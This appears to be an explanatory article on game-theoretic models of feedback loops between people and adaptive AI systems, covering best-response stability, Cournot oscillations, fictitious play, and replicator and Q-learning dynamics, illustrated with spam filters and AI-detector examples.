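# Feedback loops between people and AI that adapt to each other: when they converge, cycle or drift

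## What is a feedback loop between people and AI, in the language of games?

A feedback loop between people and AI arises when people change what they do in response to an AI system, and the system (or the company that trains it) changes in response to them. In a familiar example, a video site's recommender system suggests clips, viewers click on some, the site retrains its model on the clicks, and the new model makes suggestions to viewers whose tastes the old one has already influenced. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) uses its title term for any process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other, and describes the cycle of choices, training and new choices as potentially endless. Over time, both sides may settle down, repeat the same series of changes, change erratically or drift somewhere new.

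The terms for describing a feedback loop between people and AI come from game theory and the theory of dynamical systems. Game theory studies interactions in which each party's result depends on what the others do and, according to the opening definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the outcome may be one that no party intended. The theory of dynamical systems is the mathematics of quantities that change according to a rule.

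### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In a game, each player chooses from a set of actions and receives a payoff, a number that depends on everyone's actions. For example, a sender trying to get messages past a filter can write in style A or style B, and the filter can check for only one style at a time. If the filter checks for the style the sender used, it blocks the message and scores 1, while the sender scores 0. If it checks for the other style, the message gets through and the scores are reversed. Game theorists call this game matching pennies, after a game in which one player wins when two coins show the same face and the other wins when they differ.

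A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against what the other is doing. If the filter checks for A, the sender's best response is to write in B, and the filter's best response to that is to check for B. For any pair of single actions, the losing side would do better by switching.

Players can also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and its payoff is the average it yields. Suppose the filter checks for A with probability q. Style A then gets through with probability 1 − q and style B with probability q, so the sender prefers A when q is below one half, prefers B when q is above it, and is indifferent when q equals one half. The filter is likewise indifferent when the sender uses each style half the time. When both sides randomise half and half, half the messages get through and neither side can gain by changing only its own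 strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in this game.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may mix, which means choosing among their actions with set probabilities. In Nash's terms, one combination of strategies "counters" another if each strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. Nash mapped each combination to the set of all combinations that counter it. Payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, and any mixture of two best responses is also a best response, so Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some combination belongs to its own set. The proof does not show how to reach that equilibrium.

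A spam filter can be a player in a game even if it has no beliefs or desires. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) objects that classical game theory tacitly assumes that every player has them, an assumption that does not carry over to AI. To study feedback loops, it is enough to treat the machine's payoff as whatever score its training or updating pushes up, such as clicks, accuracy or blocked messages. People need not calculate their best responses either, as long as they tend to move towards what works.

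### From a game to a loop

A game on its own does not move. To get a loop one has to add an update rule for each side, meaning a rule by which a player changes its action or strategy after seeing what happened. Write h(t) for what the human side does at step t and m(t) for what the machine does. The loop is then a pair of coupled updates:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), m(t))

m(t+1) = G(h(t), m(t))

F and G can be almost any update rules. For example, a player might switch to its best response, copy a more successful neighbour, or shift its probabilities slightly in whichever direction increases its payoff. In the sender's game, we assume the two sides take turns, each switching to its best response.

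| Move | Who moves | Sender's style | Filter checks for | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A | A | blocked |
| 1 | Sender | B | A | gets through |
| 2 | Filter | B | B | blocked |
| 3 | Sender | A | B | gets through |
| 4 | Filter | A | A | blocked |

After four moves, play is back where it started, and the cycle repeats for as long as both sides keep to their rules. (Turn-taking still fits the two equations if one step covers a move by each side, because h(t) and m(t) already determine the new style that the filter reacts to.) If both sides move at once, play still passes through the same four states in the same order. This is peculiar to very small games. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, show that in large games the order of moves can determine whether play settles at all.

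Over one lap the sender has used each style half the time, the filter has checked for each half the time, and half the messages got through. These averages exactly match the equilibrium, although play was never at the equilibrium. Only the averages match, since nobody can predict the next message at the equilibrium, whereas anyone who has watched one lap of the cycle can predict all the others. Other cycles may not match the equilibrium even on average. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) discusses fictitious play, a rule under which each player best-responds to the other's whole past record. When fictitious play follows a stable cycle of four steps, the smallest length possible, the average of play tends to a Nash equilibrium. In two-player games with an equilibrium that gives every action some probability, the average does not tend to a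 Nash equilibrium when the cycle is longer.

Schools have a version of the sender's game. Jacobs, in *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans*, describes a checker that rated a student's essay "18% AI-written" because of the word "devoid". The student replaced it with "without" and the score fell to zero. Another student, who wrote all her own work, began running drafts through AI tools to check whether a detector would flag them, and revised them accordingly. These are anecdotes, and they cover only the sender's moves. The loop closes when detector makers retrain their detectors on the new way of writing.

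### Where a loop can go

A fixed point is a state that the update rules leave unchanged, so F returns the same h and G returns the same m. If both sides already play strict best responses to each other, best-response updating leaves them there, which is why people often mention equilibria and fixed points together. But a fixed point can fail to be an equilibrium. Under pure imitation, a population in which everyone writes in style A will stay with A even if B has a higher payoff, because nobody is using B for others to copy.

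A fixed point is stable if small disturbances die out. Suppose the payoffs change so that the sender and the machine are on the same side. For example, a person fills in a form, a program reads it, and both score 1 when their formats match. Both using A is now a robust fixed point, because A is still the person's best response if the program switches to B in one case out of ten. The half-and-half equilibrium of the filter game is not robust in this way. If the filter checks for A with probability 0.51, the sender's best response is to use B every time. Even at exactly one half, the sender has no reason to keep mixing evenly, since every strategy gives the same expected score.

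In a cycle, play leaves a state and returns to it at regular intervals. In chaos, play stays within bounds but neither settles nor repeats, and two starts that differ very slightly soon end up far apart, even though the rules involve no chance. Short-term forecasts of a chaotic loop can therefore be good while long-term ones are useless. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, recall why chaos in continuous time requires at least three changing quantities. With only two, paths cannot cross, so play must in effect approach a point or a cycle.

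Drift is lasting movement that neither settles at a point nor returns to where it was. Suppose the sender invents style C, the filter's operator adds a check for C, and the sender then invents D. The game itself is changing because the list of actions grows. The students' habits could drift too. If each round of detection makes their prose a little blander and they never recover their old vocabulary, the players themselves will have changed by the tenth round.

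The statement that a loop "has an equilibrium" is weak, because Nash's theorem makes it true of every finite game. Whether play reaches the equilibrium depends on the update rules, and in the filter game two sensible rules never reach it. Those rules switch outright, but *Agentic Markets* (2025) shows that standard gradient learning, which adjusts probabilities in small steps, also cycles in matching pennies. Milionis and colleagues prove that in some games every continuous rule without memory or randomness has starting points from which play does not end at a Nash equilibrium.

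A stable equilibrium can still be a bad one. In the form-filling game, suppose format B takes both sides twice the effort, so that a match on B is worth half as much as a match on A. Both using B remains a stable fixed point, because a player who switches alone produces a mismatch and gets nothing. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a richer model with the same feature. People choose between working alone, where the payoff is proportional to their skill, and working with AI, where the payoff is a fixed benefit minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the share of people using AI, because similar outputs lose their originality. Practice builds skill up to a maximum of 1, and reliance on AI wears it down, in the worst case to 0. In the paper's main illustration, the benefit of AI is 0.6 and the full penalty is 0.25. If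 everyone works alone, everyone gets 1, and a switch to AI would bring only 0.6. If everyone uses AI, everyone gets 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, but someone who goes back to working alone has no skill left and at first gets nothing. Leaving aside a small rate of random switching that the model also includes, both states are stable, though the payoff when everyone uses AI is about a third of the payoff when everyone works alone. The numbers were chosen for illustration, so they show that such a trap is possible but not how likely it is.

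A loop that never settles can also be better for the players than one that settles at an equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite a family of three-player games in which play converges to a six-step cycle, with payoffs that can be much higher than at the game's only equilibrium.

### Three forms of the loop

The equations leave open what a "step" is, and in practice it ranges from a fraction of a second to months.

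In the shortest feedback loops, a person and a machine adjust to each other during a single interaction. For example, a driver eases off the wheel as the steering assistance takes over, and the assistance responds to the lighter grip. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) mentions socially interactive agents, which adapt to a user's personality and preferences while the user's behaviour shifts in response. In these loops, h and m are typically continuous quantities, such as a force or a tone of voice, and the loop may settle or fail before the interaction ends.

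The two sides can also adjust over repeated games, where each acts, sees the result and tries something else next time. Matching pennies was one of the first games in which a machine did this against people. In 1953 the information theorist Claude Shannon wrote a memo on a "mind-reading" machine that guessed which way a person would push a lever. As Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) explains, the machine scored a point for each right guess and the person for each wrong one, and the machine looked for patterns in the person's play and remembered them. Bell Labs had a relay machine for the same game. The abstract of *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (posted online in 2009) gives a practical motive, which is that a telephone company serves many people whose needs keep changing and would like equipment that adjusts to them. *Beating humans in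 a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) presents a program that continually revises its model of how the human player decides. In Go, people and programs have taken turns adapting to each other, a pattern that *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (2026) treats as a general principle.

The slowest form is retraining on a population's behaviour. Here h is the population's behaviour, m is a model that a company periodically fits to data about that behaviour, and the update rule G is the training procedure. For example, Han and colleagues describe people who change their recorded characteristics because an algorithm classifies them, which shifts the data and prompts the operator to retrain. Chatbots also fit this form. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that companies refine language models with human feedback, and that the refined models then influence the feedback people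 give next. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) take the word "coevolution" more literally and model human and AI populations that affect each other's growth, with natural selection as the update rule.

### What is particular to people and AI

Librarians and television also influenced people's choices and responded to them. Pedreschi and colleagues accept this but argue that recommenders have magnified five things at once: pervasiveness, persuasiveness, traceability, speed and complexity. The differences that matter most in game terms are the following.

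The two sides adapt at different speeds, and which side is faster depends on the loop. Han and colleagues stress that AI systems can process vast datasets and change their behaviour much faster than people, who learn from experience and from one another. But a student can swap a word within a minute, while a detector stays the same until its maker releases a new version.

One model often interacts with many people. Pedreschi and colleagues separate recommenders on large platforms, which influence large parts of a population at once, from tutors or diagnostic tools, which mostly deal with one user at a time. A popular chat assistant fits both descriptions, since it talks to one person at a time but millions of people talk to the same model. No single user noticeably affects the next version of the model, so no user has a reason to take that effect into account, but all users together determine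 what the next version will be. Giving many people the same advice can also make the advice wrong. For example, a route that a navigation service recommends as "eco-friendly" stops being so if the service sends too many drivers down it.

Each side's goals are largely hidden from the other. A user rarely knows what score a recommender's training maximises, and the company cannot tell from a click whether the user was interested or bored. Each side has to predict the other from behaviour alone. Loewith (2025), in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, hypothesises that how well each predicts the other shapes what kind of relationship develops, how stable it is and who holds power in it. Loewith observes that people have generally been the better predictors in their relationships with animals, plants and tools.

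Finally, human behaviour is also training data, so a person's move in a retraining loop changes the AI itself, and not just its next move as in an ordinary game. Pedreschi and colleagues found that these loops are hard to study despite all this recording. The available data typically show what users chose but omit the recommendations they had seen beforehand, and outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. A researcher may thus see part of F and almost none of G. Pedreschi and colleagues ask for data that follow the same loop through many turns and record the recommendations, the users' reactions and the retraining each time.

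## When does repeated best response settle down?

A feedback loop settles down when disturbances shrink on their way round it. The condition for this is easiest to find when both sides choose an amount, not one action from a list. Suppose that a spammer decides how many messages to send and a filter's operator decides how strict to make the filter. Write h for the spammer's volume and m for the filter's strictness, both measured from their equilibrium levels, so that h and m are zero at the equilibrium. The best responses are

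h = a·m and m = b·h

Here a is negative, because a stricter filter makes sending spam less worthwhile, and b is positive, because more spam calls for a stricter filter. Best responses are usually curves, but a smooth curve looks straight up close, so a and b stand for the slopes at the equilibrium. The resulting test is local, meaning it covers only small disturbances.

### The test for two players

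If both sides switch fully to their best responses at the same moment, the loop is

h(t+1) = a·m(t)

m(t+1) = b·h(t)

Substituting one equation into the other gives h(t+2) = ab·h(t). The product ab is the loop gain, the factor by which each trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance. The disturbance dies out if |ab| is below 1 and grows if |ab| is above 1. The eigenvalues of the update matrix, which are the factors by which it multiplies particular patterns of disturbance, are ±√(ab). The spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, is √|ab|, which is below 1 exactly when |ab| is.

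Stability depends only on the product ab. With a = 0.1 and b = 5, the loop gain is 0.5 and the loop is stable, although a disturbance of 1 in h first causes a disturbance of 5 in m. The condition is the same if the two sides take turns, because each full round multiplies the disturbance by ab.

The sign of ab determines how the loop moves. A disturbance comes back on the same side of the equilibrium if ab is positive, and on the opposite side if ab is negative, as with the spammer and the filter. When ab is negative, the eigenvalues are imaginary and the pair (h, m) spirals around the equilibrium, either inwards or outwards.

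### Smaller steps

People and companies rarely jump all the way to a best response. *Nash Equilibrium and Robust Stability in Dynamic Games* (2010) models firms whose output is a weighted average of their past output and their best reply. If each side moves a fraction α of the way, the loop becomes

h(t+1) = (1 − α)·h(t) + α·a·m(t)

m(t+1) = (1 − α)·m(t) + α·b·h(t)

and its eigenvalues are 1 − α ± α√(ab). When ab is negative, their squared absolute value is (1 − α)² + α²|ab|, which is below 1 when α < 2/(1 + |ab|). Take a = −2 and b = 2, so that ab = −4. Full responses double the disturbance at every step, but any α below 2/5 = 0.4 makes the loop converge. The table compares this loop with one in which ab = +4.

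| Fraction α moved per step | Long-run factor per step, ab = −4 | Long-run factor per step, ab = +4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full response) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.05 |

When ab is negative, each side overshoots because it moves to where it should be if the other stood still, but the other side also moves. A shorter step helps because it stops before the other side's reaction has made it wrong. Very short steps also converge, but slowly. For ab = −4, a step size of α = 0.2 converges fastest.

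No step size α stabilizes a loop with ab above 1, because its larger eigenvalue, 1 + α(√(ab) − 1), exceeds 1 for every positive α. Each side's deviation from equilibrium prompts a larger deviation by the other, and smaller steps only slow the movement away from equilibrium. For instance, a driver and the steering assistance may each do less as the other does more. Both slopes are then negative, so their product is positive. If it exceeds 1, shared control is unstable and one side ends up doing nearly all the steering.

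The two sides can differ in how cautiously they move. If they move fractions α₁ and α₂ of the way each time and ab is negative, the same calculation shows that the loop converges when 1/α₁ + 1/α₂ > 1 + |ab|. With ab = −4, it converges even if the spammer always responds fully, as long as the filter's operator moves less than a quarter of the way each time. A company that cannot slow its users down can therefore still make this kind of loop converge by taking small enough steps itself.

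### Many players

With more players, a matrix of each player's responses to the others replaces a and b. *Linearly Coupled Communication Games* (2009) uses the general form of the test, which is that simultaneous linear best responses converge if and only if every eigenvalue of this matrix has absolute value below 1.

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much of the same product to make, and the price falls as total output rises. With a linear price and constant unit costs, whether repeated best response settles down depends on the number of firms. A firm's best response is to cut its output by half a unit for each extra unit the others make. Suppose n firms all start one unit above their equilibrium output. Each responds to the others' n − 1 extra units by moving to (n − 1)/2 units below equilibrium. With two firms, the deviation halves at each step. With three, it flips between one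 unit above and one below for ever, and with four it grows by half at each step. Palander and Theocharis found this pattern independently, as Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) recount in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*. Adding firms doesn't make any one firm react more strongly, but the reactions add up. The same can happen when one AI system informs many people at once. For example, drivers who each react mildly to the same congestion report can overshoot together.

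Partial adjustment helps here too, and n firms converge if α < 4/(n + 1). For four firms, this means each moves less than 80% of the way to its best response. Without partial adjustment, play can move further from the equilibrium each round, but only up to a point, because no firm can produce less than nothing. The linear test shows that play moves away from the equilibrium but not where it ends up. Liu and colleagues prove that when output can't be negative, simultaneous play ends either at an equilibrium or in a two-period cycle, even if the firms' costs differ.

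Repeated best response converges to a single fixed point from every starting point if the update is a contraction, meaning it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. A contraction cannot have two fixed points, because the update would have to both preserve and shrink the distance between them. The update is a contraction if the sizes of each player's responses to all the others, ignoring signs, add up to at most some fixed k below 1 in every state. Then, whenever two states differ by at most d for each player, the best responses to them differ by at most kd. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, point out that a condition of this type suits networks in which only a few neighbours influence each player. *Structural Solutions For Additively Coupled Sum Constrained Games* (2010) derives a contraction from a bound on a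 spectral radius, and its result holds whether players update together or in turn. The threshold below which repeated retraining of a model converges is also a contraction condition.

### Games with a global guarantee

Some games settle for reasons that have little to do with how steep the responses are. In a potential game, whenever one player switches actions, its payoff changes by exactly as much as a single function shared by all players, called the potential. If players move one at a time and switch only to improve, every move raises the potential. A finite game has finitely many combinations of actions, so the moves must eventually stop, and they can stop only where no player can improve by switching alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. Cournot competition is a potential game, and Liu and colleagues note that firms that update one at a time do reach the equilibrium.

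The argument fails when players move at the same time. In the form-filling game, where a person and a program both score 1 if their formats match, their shared payoff is the potential. But if the person starts with A and the program with B, both switch, the formats still differ, and both switch back. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, prove that with two players, a random potential and a large enough number of actions, simultaneous best responses enter a two-step cycle within ten steps with at least 95% probability. Each state in the cycle combines one player's action from one equilibrium with the other player's action from another. But in their simulations with three or more players, the probability of reaching an equilibrium approached one as the number of actions grew.

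In a game with strategic complements, a player's best response rises when the others raise their actions. For example, people may hand more tasks to an assistant the more its maker automates, and the maker may automate more the more tasks people hand over. Suppose both start at the lowest possible level. Their first responses cannot be lower than that, and their next responses, to higher levels, cannot be lower than the first. Both sides climb until they reach the lowest equilibrium. From the highest possible level they descend to the highest equilibrium in the same way, and play from any other start stays between these two paths. If there is only one equilibrium, play must reach it. If there are several, the outcome depends on the start, and an equilibrium with ab above 1 is a tipping point between a lower and a higher one. (Simultaneous moves can also cycle between equilibria, as they do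 in the form-filling game.)

Other games settle because each player eventually has only one reasonable action left. An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, and a player who best-responds never uses it. Suppose that detailed prompts serve a user better than vague ones however the assistant answers, and that full answers score better than brief ones when prompts are detailed. The user switches to detailed prompts at the first update, and the assistant gives full answers by the second. Game theorists call a game dominance-solvable if repeatedly eliminating dominated actions leaves one action per player. Players who best-respond then reach that combination in finitely many rounds, whatever order they update in, provided that everyone keeps updating.

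When actions are continuous quantities, a condition called strong monotonicity can guarantee convergence. Suppose each player has a loss and moves downhill on it, at a speed equal to the slope of the loss in the player's own action. For any two states, the difference in each player's slope is multiplied by the difference in its action, and the results are added up. The game is strongly monotone if this sum is always at least μ times the squared distance between the states, for some fixed positive μ. At an equilibrium inside the allowed range, every player's slope is zero, so the condition means that the players' joint movement from any other state has a component towards the equilibrium. In continuous time, their distance to the equilibrium must therefore shrink.

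In discrete steps, part of the movement is sideways, and a step that is too long can carry the players further from equilibrium. Steps smaller than 2μ/L² avoid this, where L is the largest ratio between a change in the slopes and a change in the state. The cost functions ½h² − a·h·m and ½m² − b·h·m produce the spammer's and the filter's linear best responses, and a downhill step of size α on them is the same as partial adjustment by α. With a = −2 and b = 2, μ is 1 and L² is 5, so the step-size limit is again 0.4.

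Parise and Ozdaglar explain that potential games with a strongly convex potential (a cost surface shaped like a bowl) are a special case of strongly monotone games, but monotone games can also include rotating interactions, which have no potential. They also show that some network conditions guarantee convergence in continuous time but not for simultaneous full responses. The four-firm Cournot market is an example of this difference. *Contractivity of Distributed Optimization and Nash Seeking Dynamics* (2023) derives contraction conditions for both downhill movement and continuous best response and shows when the two conditions are equivalent.

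All these classes are special cases. In *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, Wiese and Heinrich (2020) show that when players take turns best-responding in games with random payoffs, the share of games that converge goes to zero as the number of players or actions grows.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player best-responds to how often the other has used each action so far. These recorded frequencies move in shrinking steps, because after t rounds a new observation shifts them only 1/(t + 1) of the way towards the latest action. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) lists other classes that converge, including potential games and, apart from degenerate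 cases, two-player games in which one player has only two actions. Lloyd Shapley found a game outside these classes where fictitious play does not converge.

The frequencies, which serve as the players' beliefs about each other, converge, but the actions themselves can stay predictable, as in the cycle between the sender and the filter. In a rock-paper-scissors example from *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026), both players repeat each action in runs that get three rounds longer with each pass through the cycle.

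Convergence can also be extremely slow. It is usually measured by the gap, which is how much the two players together could still gain by best-responding to each other's recorded frequencies. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved the conjecture with a game of ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3), whatever rule the players use to break ties. Abernethy and colleagues then proved that no fixed power of t describes the worst-case rate for all zero-sum games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). With k = 4 there are 20 actions, and halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds. A person who plays a few hundred rounds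 against a program may therefore see little convergence.

Moon proves that in some zero-sum games a player's frequencies approach the set of equilibria but never converge to a single equilibrium, even over infinitely many rounds. This can happen in the sender's game against the filter if we add a third style that the filter blocks a quarter of the time, whatever it checks for. At equilibrium the sender always uses the third style, and the filter may check for A with any probability from ¼ to ¾. If the filter starts without a record, its share of checks for A never converges, however the players break ties.

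### When one side learns faster

In simultaneous gradient play, both players repeatedly take a small step downhill on their own loss functions. Each player's learning rate is its step size per unit of slope. A stationary point is a state where both slopes are zero. Changing the learning rates cannot move the stationary points, because a learning rate only multiplies a slope.

How fast one player learns relative to the other can change which stationary points are stable. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) studies two players who each control one number. If steps are small, a Nash equilibrium that is stable at one ratio of learning rates is stable at all of them. But some stationary points are not Nash equilibria, because a player may be at the top of its own cost curve, where the slope is also zero. In one of the paper's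 examples, a zero-sum game, player one is at such a peak, and player two's reactions push it back whenever it starts to leave. This point is stable when both players learn at the same rate. From the paper's numbers, it becomes unstable once player two learns less than 0.4 times as fast as player one, because the push then comes too late.

When each player controls several numbers, changing the learning rates can make a stable Nash equilibrium unstable. Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues prove in a companion paper that this cannot happen in zero-sum games. They also describe equilibria of potential games as not robust, in general, to the ratio of the rates. That is too pessimistic for small steps, because both players move downhill on the same surface at any speed, so a strict minimum stays stable. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) covers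 leader-follower (Stackelberg) equilibria of zero-sum games. Some of these are unstable at equal rates but become stable over a range of unequal ones.

Unequal rates can also speed up convergence. In a mostly rotating game in the companion paper, play converged fastest when one side learned about 28 times as fast as the other. Unequal rates can also determine which equilibrium play reaches. In *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, Chasnov (2024) simulated a game in which two players choose positions on a circle, each wanting to be near its own target and far from the other player. The game has two stable equilibria. From the same starting positions, players with equal rates reached one, while players whose rates differed tenfold could reach the other.

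### Do people fit the assumptions?

The local test assumes that people move towards their best response. In *What Do You Want To Know?*, Bigoni ran Cournot experiments with software that tracked which information participants looked up, and found that best response was the main component of their learning. People can also move towards their best response without seeing what the other player does. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had 20 people move a mouse or finger to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on the hidden action of an adaptive machine. The participants' typical actions were consistent with the best responses that the theory predicted.

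It is less clear whether the test's predictions hold for people. In *Learning to play Cournot duopoly strategies*, Cox and Walker found that after a few periods people in two-firm markets played stable equilibria in the interior of the range but not unstable ones, as the test suggests. But they also failed to play stable equilibria at the boundary, where they would be expected to settle. In *Stability of the Cournot Process*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002) put people in four-firm markets, where simultaneous best responses should make outputs swing ever more widely. These growing swings did not appear, and the market behaved no differently from one in which inertia should have produced convergence. Huck and colleagues examined several learning rules as possible explanations for this. In theory, imitation could steady such a market. If four firms gave equal weight to best response and to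 copying the others' average output, a shared deviation of one unit would become a quarter of a unit at the next step instead of one and a half. A test that assumes only best responses may therefore predict instability in a market that would settle.

The global guarantees depend on the game as well as on the people playing it. When a person and an assistant both gain from a task going well, they are playing something close to a potential game, whereas a spammer and a spam filter are not. Retraining can help when both sides gain, because a company that keeps a model fixed while users get used to it is in effect taking turns with them. All the guarantees assume that payoffs and available actions stay the same, which becomes less plausible the longer the loop runs.

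The results on learning rates apply to people only if people learn in small downhill steps, as gradient descent does, and the experiment with the bar suggests that they do not. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden had the machine use gradient descent at seven different speeds. At the slowest speed, play ended near the Nash equilibrium, and at the fastest it ended near the point that is best for a human who leads and a machine that follows. If the people had also been using gradient descent, changing the machine's speed could not have changed where play ended.

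## Which tools of evolutionary game theory describe the loop?

Best-response updating assumes that a player switches as soon as another action has a higher payoff. Change in a large population is usually more gradual. A few people try something new, others notice that it works, and its share grows. Evolutionary game theory models how these shares change. John Maynard Smith and George Price laid its foundations in 1973 to explain why fighting animals often hold back. The equations do not depend on genes, so they also describe people who copy one another and programs that learn by trial and error.

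### Replicator dynamics in two populations

Under the replicator dynamics, the central equations of the field, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average in its population. Suppose that many senders meet many filters at random. Let x be the share of senders who write in style A, and y the share of filters that check for A. Scoring a loss as −1 instead of 0 makes the game zero-sum and changes no best response. Style A then earns 1 − 2y on average and style B earns 2y − 1, so style A beats the senders' average by 2(1 − x)(1 − 2y). Multiplying by the share x gives the first equation below, and the same steps for the filters give the other:

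x' = 2x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

y' = 2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Here x' and y' are rates of change. Senders move away from the style that most filters check for, and filters move towards the style that most senders use. Change is slow when x is close to 0 or 1, because there are either few users of a style to copy or few people left to convert.

### Why the same equations describe a learner

The equations also describe one sender and one filter if x and y are probabilities. Suppose the sender learns by reinforcement. Each time a message gets through, the sender moves the probability of the style it used a small fraction θ of the way towards 1, and after a blocked message it changes nothing. With probability x(1 − y) the sender uses A and succeeds, which raises x by θ(1 − x). With probability (1 − x)y it uses B and succeeds, which lowers x by θx. The average change in x is θx(1 − x)(1 − 2y), which is the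 replicator equation apart from a constant that sets the speed.

Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that a learner of this kind stays close to the replicator path over any fixed period if its steps are small enough. In the very long run, chance can move the learner away from that path. For example, a sender that happens to reach x = 1 never tries B again.

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) derives the replicator equation from another learning rule, multiplicative weights. Under this rule, a player adds up what each action would have earned so far and chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total. For the sender, ln(x/(1 − x)) is then the difference between the two styles' totals, and it grows at the rate 2(1 − 2y), the current difference in payoff. Its rate of change is also x'/(x(1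 − x)), and setting the two rates equal gives the sender's equation again. This rule requires more information than reinforcement, since the sender has to know what the unused style would have earned.

### Circling for ever

In the filter game, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant over time. The time derivative of its logarithm is the sum of (1 − 2x)·2(1 − 2y) from the sender and (1 − 2y)·2(2x − 1) from the filter, which cancel. The product reaches its maximum, 1/16, at the equilibrium, where x and y are both one half. Play that starts elsewhere has a smaller product, so it never reaches the equilibrium and stays on a closed curve around it.

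If play starts at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. Most senders use A, so filters move towards A, and senders then start to leave it. Because the product stays at 0.04, y(1 − y) must equal 0.16 when x has fallen to 0.5, so y is 0.8. Play continues to x = 0.2 and y = 0.5, then to x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, and back to the start. Both probabilities swing between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. One lap takes about 7.0 units of time, compared with 2π, or about 6.3, for a very small circle. Half the messages get through over a lap, as in the best-response cycle.

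If something pushes play from one of these closed curves to another, play stays on the new curve because nothing in the equations brings it back. Small changes to the learning rule can therefore make play move inwards or outwards.

### What exploration changes

Q-learning is a standard way for programs to learn from rewards. The learner keeps an estimate of each action's payoff, usually written Q, and after trying an action moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the payoff it received. It prefers actions with high estimates but sometimes tries the others. In one common version, it picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of Q/T, where T is the temperature. At a high temperature, all actions are almost equally likely.

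Karl Tuyls and co-authors showed that, when learning steps are small, this kind of Q-learning follows the replicator equations with an added exploration term. (The derivation assumes that the learner updates the estimates for all its actions equally often.) In suitable units of time, the filter game becomes

x' = x(1 − x)[2(1 − 2y) − T·ln(x/(1 − x))]

y' = y(1 − y)[2(2x − 1) − T·ln(y/(1 − y))]

The logarithm is positive when a probability is above one half and negative when it is below, so the new term always pushes that probability back towards one half. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is no longer constant. Its logarithm grows at the rate T[(2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x)) + (2y − 1)·ln(y/(1 − y))], which is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, so play spirals inward instead of circling. Close to the equilibrium, each lap multiplies the distance from it by e^(−2πT). A temperature of 0.1 therefore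 reduces the distance to about 53% of its previous value per lap, and a temperature of 0.01 reduces it to about 94%. In games where the equilibrium is not an even mix, the same term also shifts the resting point, so play settles near the Nash equilibrium.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, found a similar contrast in a larger game between AI users and developers. Developers choose between safe and unsafe systems. Users have five strategies, which differ in whether they adopt a system and how often they check it. When a check costs 0.5 and a safe system brings a benefit of 4, the share of safe developers in the replicator equations swings between high and low values. Users stop checking once most systems are safe, and developers then switch to unsafe ones. Users start checking again, which makes safety worthwhile for developers.

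Bashir and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 100 developers who learned by Q-learning and picked a random action 1% of the time. All of these simulations settled down. They don't isolate the effect of exploration, because the Q-learners also learned from their own results instead of copying others. But the rate of exploration did affect where they settled. When each check reduced the payoff by 2, developers became unsafe and users stopped adopting with 1% random actions, while 56% of developers stayed safe with 10%.

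### Recurrence in zero-sum games

The circling also occurs in games with more than two actions and under learning rules other than the replicator equations. Mertikopoulos and colleagues study a family of rules called "follow the regularised leader" in continuous time. Under these rules, a player picks the mixed strategy with the highest accumulated payoff minus a penalty, which typically discourages putting all the weight on one action. Different penalties give different rules, including multiplicative weights and a form of gradient learning.

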